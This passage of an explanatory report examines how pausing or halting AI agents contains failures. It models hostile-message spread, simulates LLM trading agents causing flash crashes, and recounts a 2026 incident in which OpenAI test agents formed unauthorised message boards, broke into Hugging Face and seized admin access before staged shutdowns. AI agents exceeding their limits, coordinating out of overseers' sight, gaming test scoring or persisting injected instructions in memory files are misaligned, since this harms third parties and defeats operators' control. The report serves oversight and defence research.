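The number of agents that read each message matters as much as the model's resistance. If a developer cuts the success rate to a tenth but messages reach ten times as many agents, R stays the same. On a forum where every agent reads every post, 11 agents are enough to push R above 1 even at a 10.7% success rate. With ten readers per message at that rate, an attacker has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak in one attempt and a 78% chance in ten independent attempts.

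These figures probably overstate the danger from any one message, since an agent may obey a hostile instruction without passing it on. The models in the table are also no longer the newest. The *AgentWorm* rates include passing the message on, and with five contacts per agent they give an R of 2.0 to 4.2, but they come from different models and allow repeated attempts.

The calculation also assumes that every message reaches 20 new agents, each of which decides independently. In a closed chat of 21 agents, all the agents read the same messages, so the spread ends there unless one also belongs to another group. But a few agents may have far more readers than the average. A compromised agent with 1,000 readers can compromise about 107 others in a single step, even if most agents have too few readers to keep the spread going.

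R determines whether a failure can grow, but its speed also depends on how long each agent takes to pass the message on. In one logged *AgentWorm* run, an agent sent the hostile message to a newcomer less than two minutes after receiving it. The newcomer happened to arrive at the right moment. An agent that checks its messages twice a day would take much longer.

### How much time does a pause buy?

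Suppose 100,000 agents share a network, the number of compromised agents doubles every 10 minutes, and defenders notice when 1,000 agents, or 1% of the population, are compromised. If R is 2.14, each generation takes about 11 minutes. Starting from one compromised agent, it takes about 100 minutes to reach 1,000.

Growth is nearly exponential at first. It slows later because more and more of the messages go to agents that are already compromised. The logistic curve describes this pattern. If *t* is the number of minutes since detection, then

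compromised share = 1 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*/10))

In other words, the ratio of compromised to sound agents doubles every 10 minutes. It is 1 to 99 at detection. An hour later, after six doublings, it is 64 to 99, so about 39% of all agents are compromised.

| Time for the number to double | Compromised if the pause starts after 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 24,000 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
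| 10 minutes | 1,400 | 7,500 | 39,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,060 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

The 30-minute column shows a realistic response time for people acting quickly, since small groups of key holders typically took that long to stop attacks on blockchain services. That would be fast enough if the number of affected agents doubled every hour, but useless if it doubled every minute. Computer worms have spread even faster. Infections by the Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). A hostile message would probably spread more slowly among agents, which need time to read and write, but it could still spread faster than people could coordinate a response by conference call.

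Late detection delays a pause as much as a late decision does. If defenders notice the spread at 10,000 compromised agents instead of 1,000, they lose about 35 minutes. Even noticing it at 1% may be optimistic. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents' coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless conversation, even to someone who can read every message.

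Now suppose a full pause starts after five minutes, when about 1,400 agents are compromised. Nothing spreads during the pause, and cleaning halves the number every 30 minutes, so about 350 remain after an hour. If all the agents then restart under unchanged conditions and cleaning stops, the number doubles every 10 minutes as before and returns to 1,400 in 20 minutes.

The hour-long pause delays the outbreak by 80 minutes, 60 during the pause and another 20 while it grows back to its earlier size. It then follows the same path as it would have without the pause and reaches just as many agents. Doubling the length of the pause doubles the delay, as long as some copies survive.

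Models of Covid-19 lockdowns give similar results. Rawson, Huntingford and Bonsall (2020), in *Temporary "Circuit Breaker" Lockdowns Could Effectively Delay a COVID-19 Second Wave Infection*, simulated a short lockdown in Britain followed by a return to an R of 1.6. A strict 20-day lockdown, with an R of 0.4, delayed the peak by about 75 days, and a weak one, with an R of 1.2, delayed it by about 40. Neither made the peak much lower, because almost as many people could still catch the disease when the lockdown ended. Rawson and colleagues still thought a delay worthwhile if it kept the peak away from the hospitals' busiest months, and advised having other measures ready for when the lockdown ended.

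For the agents, an 80-minute delay is worthwhile if someone can use it to write a filter for the hostile message. Otherwise, everyone loses an hour of work and the defenders still face the same outbreak.

The assumption that cleaning halves the number of compromised agents every 30 minutes may be too optimistic. Under it, defenders clean 700 agents in the first half hour when 1,400 start out compromised, but almost 20,000 when 39,000 do. A team that could clean only 700 every half hour would need one hour for 1,400 agents and 28 hours for 39,000. Stopping 55 minutes earlier would then shorten the clean-up by more than a day.

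### What if some channels stay open?

A pause may not block all the ways agents affect each other. An operator might block their messages but forget a shared folder, or pause the agents on one platform while their owners' other agents keep running. Suppose these gaps let the hostile message spread at some fraction of its normal speed throughout the hour, while cleaning continues as before.

| Share of normal spread that continues | Compromised at the end of the pause | Delay to the outbreak |
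|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 80 minutes |
| 10% | 530 | 74 minutes |
| 33% | 1,400 | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 2,700 | 50 minutes |

In this example, each 10% that leaks through shortens the delay by about six minutes. At one third, new compromises cancel out the cleaning, so the number of compromised agents holds steady during the pause. This break-even point is the doubling time divided by the time cleaning takes to halve the number, here 10 minutes divided by 30. If the number doubles every minute, the break-even point drops to about 3%, so even a small leak lets the outbreak grow during the pause.

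Research on computer worms reached a similar result. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm that searched for victims ten times as fast as Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 computers in 2001. They assumed that the 100 largest internet providers would automatically block the worm, closing 99.7% of the paths between networks. Even if the providers started blocking it in less than a second, they could not reliably keep infections below 18% of vulnerable computers within a day. Once enough computers were infected, the worm could still spread widely through the few paths left open.

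Operators may not know about all the channels between their agents. Wu and colleagues looked for hidden connections between supposedly separate runs in 14 public set-ups for testing agents. One program for testing coding agents put each run in its own container, a sealed-off workspace on a shared computer. But the containers shared a network by default, and the researchers could send information from one to the other. Switching off the network closed this path. The researchers did not test whether agents would find such a path by themselves. Their method was to place a fresh marker in one run and try to read it from another, which would also be a sensible way to test a pause.

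A pause can also leave hostile messages unread but still in place. If a compromised agent posted one just before the pause, other agents may read it when they restart. An operator would need to remove or check waiting messages, as well as clean the agents that sent them.

### Can shorter, narrower stops do the same job?

If a full pause begins as soon as defenders notice the spread, it stops 99 sound agents for every compromised one. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, studied a less disruptive option for computer networks. Their system automatically disconnected any machine that looked suspicious and reconnected it 10 seconds later, whether or not anyone had inspected it.

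In their simulation, the system caught an infected machine after about five seconds on average. The machine was therefore active for only five of every 15 seconds, and the worm spread about a third as fast. A healthy machine lost 20 seconds a day to two false alarms. If the same method worked as well on the agents in the example, the number compromised would double every 30 minutes instead of every 10. An hour after detection, about 3,900 agents would be compromised instead of 39,000, without a full pause.

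Short quarantines like these mainly slow the spread, but Zou and colleagues found that they could prevent an outbreak if staff were also removing infections at a steady rate.

Compromised agents would be hard to recognise so reliably. The simulated worm was easy to notice because it tried 4,000 addresses a second, but a compromised agent may only send another agent a polite request to update its settings. The full pause is most useful when defenders know that something is spreading but can't yet tell which agents have it.

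### What would make the stop last?

Defenders can end an outbreak by removing every copy of the hostile message, but at the rate in the example, bringing 1,400 compromised agents down to about one takes more than five hours. If R is still 2.14, a single remaining copy has an 85% chance of starting a new outbreak, which would reach 1,000 agents again in about 100 minutes.

Defenders must either check each agent's startup settings files, memory, add-ons and any shared documents it might read again, or restore everything from a backup made before the outbreak. Restoring from a backup loses the work that agents have done since then. Either way, an agent that defenders missed can reinfect a cleaned one by sending it the same message.

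This is why cleaning alone works poorly once agents are back in contact. *AgentWorm* projects how an outbreak would spread among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. Even if people cleaned half the compromised agents every cycle, the outbreak would settle at 37% to 58% of the population, depending on the AI model. With only one contact per agent per cycle, the same cleaning would end the outbreak at the average success rate.

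The alternative is to bring R below 1 before restarting. If a share *v* of agents is immune, each copy causes only R × (1 − *v*) new compromises on average, so the outbreak shrinks if

*v* > 1 − 1/R

Stopping the spread requires more than 53% of agents to be immune at an R of 2.14, and more than 76% at 4.2, the highest *AgentWorm* estimate. The formula assumes that immune agents are scattered evenly. If they all belong to one company, the message can keep spreading among other companies' agents.

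OpenClaw's optional sandbox, a sealed environment that discards an agent's changes to its own settings, stopped the attack in every *AgentWorm* trial. None of the 50 real configurations the researchers found online had it switched on. Written warnings in the agent's instructions were much less effective. The most detailed ones reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, which lowers R from 3.25 to 1.85 with five contacts per agent.

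A company that runs all the agents could switch on a sandbox everywhere during a pause, but many separate owners would take longer. After the Code Red worm, it took 16 days for most computers to get the fix, according to *Internet Quarantine*, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

Limiting how many agents can read each message may be quicker, since the platform that carries the messages can do it without changing any agent. At a success rate of 10.7%, cutting the number of readers from 20 to nine brings R down to 0.96. But restarting so close to the threshold is risky if copies remain. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the average total number of compromises that starts from one copy when R is below 1. In its simplest form it is

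total = 1 / (1 − R)

With nine readers, each remaining copy leads to about 27 compromises, including itself, so the 350 agents left after an hour's pause could lead to about 9,500 before the spread died out. With five readers, R is 0.54 and the total is about 750. A platform could start with a very low limit on readers and raise it as defenders find the remaining copies.

### Pausing when no agent is compromised

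In the warehouse shortage, a full pause stops new orders immediately, and nobody has to search the agents' memories for a hostile message. But someone must find and correct the false stock record, including any copies in other companies' systems, and cancel the panic orders. Otherwise the agents will restart, see that the part really is scarce and order more.

Defenders may also have less time to act when many agents fail at once. A failure that spreads from agent to agent starts with one and needs many rounds to reach the rest, so defenders have a chance to notice it while it is small. If 100,000 agents read the same false report at the same moment, there is no such early phase, and a pause that starts five minutes later can only limit what they do next.

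## How have halts performed in simulations with AI agents?

A false report can make hundreds of AI agents react at once even if none of them is compromised. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated stock market. They measured how language models trade in response to bad news or a falling price, filled the market with agents that imitate that behavior, and compared several ways of stopping them.

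### How three models trade on a headline

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times, because its answers varied. In every snapshot it managed 300 shares of a large company and had to buy, sell or hold. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes, and the position was either new or down 3%. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

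Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. They differed more when only the price had moved, and Luna never traded in those cases. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

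Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold every time they were shown the fake Emulex press release of 2000. When shown the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, with "the President" in place of Barack Obama's name, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 96% of cases, while Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. When the tweet named Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the report a hoax. A model that recognises an old hoax may therefore still sell on a new one.

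### What hundreds of such agents do to a market

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100, for an hour. Value traders buy whenever the price is below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. A program that sells 200 shares a second therefore pushes the price down to about $97.50, where buying matches selling. When the market has been volatile, each sale moves the price by as much as five times the usual amount, to imitate the shortage of bids in 2010.

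Up to 800 simulated agents each hold 300 shares and make a trading decision every 240 seconds. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several AI agents discuss each trade, takes roughly that long to decide. The simulated agents don't all decide at the same moment, and they buy or sell with the same probabilities as the model they imitate.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks hits the market. The fake headline lowers the price by only 0.1% if there are no agents. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by 2.6%. A crash like the one in 2010, in which a program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, lowers it by 9.2%.

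The study defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents in the market and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run, whichever model the agents imitated.

The agents had fewer shares to sell than the 120,000-share program, but they sold them faster and in larger blocks. If 400 agents sell everything within 240 seconds, they sell about 500 shares a second. These sales would lower the price by about $6 if they were spread evenly, but they arrive in blocks of 300 shares, and in a volatile market a single block can lower the price by 60 cents before value traders respond. The price fell by 9.6% on average, then recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost money because in such runs the agents sold 63% of their shares for at least 5% below what the shares were worth.

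Agents could also cause a crash without false news. DeepSeek agents sold as the price fell, so 300 of them turned the 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs. With 400, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents, which ignore price changes, had no effect on either fall.

The results for falling prices are less certain than those for the headline because they are based on only nine answers per market situation. When Wang and Saxena randomly resampled those answers, the crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%, but the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

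### Which stops worked?

Wang and Saxena compared these ways of stopping the agents:

- An order freeze blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute, without consulting the language model.
- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. It also caps each agent at 300 shares.
- A second-source rule makes agents ignore a headline until another source confirms it.
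- LULD pauses the whole market in the stock, as on US exchanges.

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Stop | Fake headline | 120,000-share sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no stop | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
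| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The order freeze did best overall. It removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and nearly all of their effect after the headline. It triggers when the price falls by three times its usual one-minute movement. In this quiet market that is only about 20 cents, so two agents selling in quick succession can be enough to trigger it. The freeze stops only the agents, which makes it closer to a kill switch on all of them at once than to a market halt. The value traders keep buying, and the price recovers.

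The loss limit worked less well against the headline because agents sold before losing anything, and 6% of runs still crashed. The second-source rule prevented the headline crash but did nothing about falling prices. It could also fail, for example if a second outlet copied the first one's story. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. No run crashed when the order freeze and the loss limit were added.

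The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what it makes the agent do. The limit in the table makes the agent stop trading and keep its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried stop-loss orders, which sell the shares at the same 3% loss. With these orders, the price collapsed by over 50% in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale lowered it further and triggered other agents' stop-losses. The 2010-sized crash became a collapse in all 150 runs. The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. Portfolio insurance also worsened the 1987 crash by selling as prices fell. All the simulated agents used the same threshold, which probably made the collapse deeper.

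Wang and Saxena tested whether a halt traps investors in a stock that has lost value by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without any stop, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the order freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, and the owners lost money from the 8% drop but didn't lose more by selling at the bottom.

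### Why LULD did not pause the headline crash

LULD did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with the headline. Its price band follows the average price over the last five minutes, and the agents sold over about four minutes, so the band moved down with the price.

Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80 (one minute at $100 and four averaging $96). The lower band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price stays just inside it. If the same drop took one minute, the average would be $99.20 and the band $94.24, so the price would hit the band.

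In the simulation, LULD reduced the average fall from 9.6% to 8.2%, but it never triggered a pause because the price never stayed at the band for the required 15 seconds. The absence of pauses may depend on details of the simulation. The real reference price changes only after the average has moved by 1%, so it lags further behind a falling price, which makes a pause more likely. But most thinly traded stocks like the simulated one have a 10% band instead of the simulation's 5% band, which makes a pause less likely.

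LULD did better against the 2010-sized crash. It paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without it. An exchange's pause can therefore help against selling by AI agents if the price falls fast enough to trigger it.

### False halts and faster agents

A trigger as sensitive as the order freeze's will also stop agents when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, 400 agents triggered it this often on average:

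| Model | Trigger at three times the usual movement | Trigger at five times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Gemini agents set off the freeze more often because they bought small dips and their own trades moved the price. At ten minutes each, 2.4 freezes an hour would stop them for up to 24 minutes. Combined with the loss limit, the looser trigger still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the result without agents.

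Even the DeepSeek rate of 0.6 freezes an hour is high compared with real markets. At that rate, a single stock would have about four freezes in a trading day, while LULD paused trading only 39 times on a typical day in 2015 across the whole US market. A false freeze does less harm than a false LULD pause because everyone except the agents can keep trading. But real prices make sharp moves that the simulated market lacks, so the false-freeze rate could be higher in practice.

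Simulated crashes were deeper when language-model agents made decisions faster. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9%, because more of them sold while the price was still falling. With the order freeze and the loss limit, the drop stayed at 9.2%. Speed is helpful in the rule that stops the agents, and that rule can act quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a model to finish reasoning.

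Crashes were less common when agents were less synchronised, but the benefit shrank as the number of agents grew. When each agent had its own interval of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. With 600 agents, it did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Mixing the three models made little difference to the headline crash, because all three sell in response to the news.

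Crashing a deeper market also takes more agents. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that Robinhood, an online broker, reported in September 2026, although all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and use the same model.

### What the simulated market leaves out

The agents followed a table of earlier answers instead of consulting a language model during the crash, which may weaken the result. Wang and Saxena tested this by having Luna make each agent's decisions live for the ten minutes after the headline, which took over 10,000 calls to the model. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, the same as with the table.

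A bigger problem is that the simulated value traders know what the stock is worth and never stop buying. In 2010 many buyers withdrew, and the E-mini pause may have helped by bringing them back. The simulation therefore can't show a halt failing because buyers stay away.

The snapshots also gave the agents prices, news and their own positions, but no warning that trading might stop. So the simulation can't show whether agents would hurry to sell before a freeze, as human traders may have done in China in 2016. An agent that could read about the rule might learn to do so.

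Finally, every agent obeyed the freeze at the same moment. If only some brokers installed it, the others' agents could keep selling, and it might protect the market much less. Wang and Saxena tried 15 variations, including one with half as many value traders and one with three times the random price movement. In all of them, the freeze and the loss limit kept the price fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. But the same people designed both the shocks and the triggers, and in every variation some buyers never withdrew and all the agents obeyed.

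A real trigger would also have less information than the one in the simulation, where the price shows almost directly how much the agents are selling. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical study of agents that share one model, treats a circuit breaker as a decision made with only a partial view of the system. This is closer to a regulator's position, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test a particular halt.

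Freezing agents can do harm if their trades keep prices accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes another simulated market, in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of trading grew, the price moved closer to the stock's true value. Wang and Saxena report that, in the same study, models given the same misleading commentary got prices wrong together. A freeze is therefore more useful when agents share bad information than when their trades are correcting a price.

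### Slowing agents that invest for households

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a slower problem, in which AI agents managing households' savings all reduce risk at the same time. It simulates daily trading in 20 large US stocks, using reshuffled blocks of real returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Half of them hold fewer shares when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Either rule is sensible for one client, but together they make many agents sell at once.

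The market-wide halt, which triggers at a 7% fall, did little to limit this selling. It triggered only in an extreme version of the model, in which every agent used these rules and agents held up to 20% of the market. Even then, it was active on just 0.32% of days.

Kohli therefore added a circuit breaker that responds to the agents' trading instead of the price, and slows it instead of stopping it. When the agents' combined trades exceed a set share of the market's usual daily volume, the breaker caps them at a lower share. The table compares its effect on the worst 1% of five-day price moves caused by the agents:

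| Breaker | Reduction in the worst falls | Days on which it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers at 10% of volume, caps at 5% | 59% | 54.4% |
| Triggers at 20%, caps at 10% | 35% | 14.6% |
| Triggers at 30%, caps at 15% | 27% | 10.2% |
| Triggers at 20%, caps at 10%, with slower orders and varied rules | 63% | 0.7% |

The tightest breaker was active on more than half of all days, so it worked more like a permanent limit on trading than an emergency halt. Spreading each trade over five days and giving agents different thresholds worked best, and the breaker was then hardly needed. Varying the thresholds and other risk settings alone reduced the worst falls by 52%. None of these measures clearly left clients worse off.

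A breaker of this kind needs data on the total trades of agents across competing platforms. Kohli tested adding random noise to these totals to protect clients' privacy. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the breaker on an extra 23 days in every 100, but with a million clients it caused no extra triggers.

### What spreading out orders can and cannot do

Suppose the agents' sales lower the market by 10%. Rules based on volatility respond to the squares of daily price changes. If the market falls 10% in one day, the square is 100. If it falls 2% a day for five days, the squares add up to 5 × 4 = 20, so these rules react only a fifth as strongly. In general, spreading a sale evenly over *H* days divides the reaction by *H*. But the total fall is still 10%, so rules based on losses should react just as strongly.

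Kohli proved this for a simplified market, but the full simulation gave nearly the opposite result:

| Rule that every agent used | Reduction from spreading orders over five days | Reduction from varying the agents' settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sell when volatility rises | 19% | 65% |
| Sell after a large loss | 34% | 8%, possibly zero |

Spreading orders did little against the volatility rule because most of the volatility came from the market itself, which slower selling can't change. Varying the agents' settings, however, stops them from all reacting on the same day. Spreading orders helped with the loss rule because a sale's effect on the price fades. In the model, a twentieth of the effect fades each day, which by itself lowers the peak of a five-day sale by about 10%. Slower selling also avoids making the market more volatile, which would increase the effect of each later sale.

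The model moves one day at a time, so it can't show a crash and recovery within minutes. It represents other investors only as a formula for how prices respond, so none of them can trade ahead of the cap or look for bargains when the agents sell. The reductions are better evidence of which measures work best than of how much they would help in a real market.

### Other kinds of agents

The type of AI can change the results. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved less predictably. A halt threshold that suits one kind of agent may therefore be wrong for another.

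BIS is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), which will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out when the managers' decisions become more alike. In its latest update, on 4 June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and reported no results. BIS doesn't mention halts in the announcement, but researchers could use the same simulation to test them.

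Some experiments outside finance offer indirect evidence about pauses. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents talk in pairs during short sessions. After each session an agent keeps only its files, not its conversation, so every agent is in effect paused between sessions. A hostile message survives the pause because the agent writes it into its files, along with instructions to spread it the next time the agent starts. In one example, the message still infected about 16% of agents at the third step of the chain.

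Repairing the original attackers may not be enough. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a group of agents that still failed after defenders had found and repaired the attackers, because other agents were already infected. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) proposes diagnosing and repairing infected agents individually instead of stopping every agent. In its model, the infection keeps growing if a healthy agent's chance of catching it is more than twice an infected agent's chance of recovering. A full pause would cut the chance of catching it to zero.

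## What happened when OpenAI stopped its own agents?

In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, twice had to stop real AI agents after some of them went beyond the limits it had set.

The first case began with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the most the models could do, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents instead found each other on an unauthorised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR's figures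 are approximate because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and it warned that these agents were often unreliable.

### Two months of warnings

The behaviour was two months old by then. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission. An internal team notices at about this time. |
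| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes a shared service. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and have a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. |

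The best chance to prevent the attack was probably an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. They could have stopped the run but did not think it necessary. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2022, when one team failed to pass on alerts.

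### A shutdown that lasted two days

The service that crashed was Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software. The agents also used it as a message board. On 5 July OpenAI shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and began blocking the routes they had used. Rebuilding the service unintentionally erased the message board.

The agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, and they had a new board by that afternoon. Shutting down the shared platform removed their messages but delayed them only briefly.

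One reason is that OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity while the earlier board existed. It later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Erasing the messages could not undo that training, so the agents could start again without a surviving copy of anything.

The test also gave the agents the same reason to look for a workaround. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. OpenAI had repaired the service and restarted the agents under much the same conditions that had caused the trouble.

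### Who ended the attack on Hugging Face?

Over 50 agents had joined the new board within a few hours of its first message, according to METR. If that took four hours, the number doubled about every 40 minutes. OpenAI unknowingly added to the growth by launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which also found the board. The board would have grown more slowly if OpenAI had not started new agents.

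At 04:38 on 11 July, agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. By early the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* reports that the whole intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that it had detected and analysed the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

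Hugging Face's defence may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs finished early on 12 July, and activity on the board then declined. METR does not know why so many finished at once. OpenAI had not ordered a stop and did not yet know that its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

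The agents also tried to stop each other, with mixed results. One asked the rest to hold while it prepared to copy some data, and others waited. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead after seeing a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline on the board. A third complained that other agents had ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part. A stop message on the board would therefore have been an unreliable way to halt the group, and OpenAI ended up shutting down the runs.

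### The stop on 19 July

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's systems came between those times. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They took control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Some of them ran on a different model from the one that had led the earlier attack. They regained administrator access with key material that previous agents had left in the shared service and that still worked after the earlier runs were stopped.

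Staff then widened the stop in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs and, at first, outgoing network access from the research environment involved |
| By 23 July | All known runs of the family of research models involved |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main research model and models derived from it |
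| 29 July | Another version from the same family, found after the earlier shutdown |

On 20 July, staff also disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The same day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

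OpenAI took hours to stop the first runs and ten days to find and shut down the last known version of the models. Although it owned every copy, it needed more than one attempt to account for them all. The version it found last was little used, and OpenAI does not report that it did any harm in the meantime.

### What else stopped, and what kept running?

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case what else could resume.

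In a separate pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that this pause was about to begin. OpenAI's announcement that day describes it as something the company had already done, but gives no start date. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

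According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products. The stop was therefore closer to a kill switch than to a full pause.

The slowdown also had another cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

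Fortune reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Of these stops, the Astra pause is the closest to a circuit breaker, because OpenAI acted at a preset threshold rather than after an accident. But people had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI paused only part of the work.

### A new rule for stopping

Before research could resume, OpenAI required stronger isolation for agents that run code, tighter limits on internet access, and automatic monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

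OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. The system should issue one within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that each one is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June, by contrast, the test had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, staff would have had to explain the alert or pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents were reading the stored secrets. An hour from first detection to pause would still be slow against a group like the one on the July board. If its membership doubled every 40 minutes, it would almost triple in that time. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down tests if nobody responds to an alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

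OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly on the board and in their reasoning. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different kind of failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the slowdown in an interview with Fortune (2026) but said that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing".

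### The September pause

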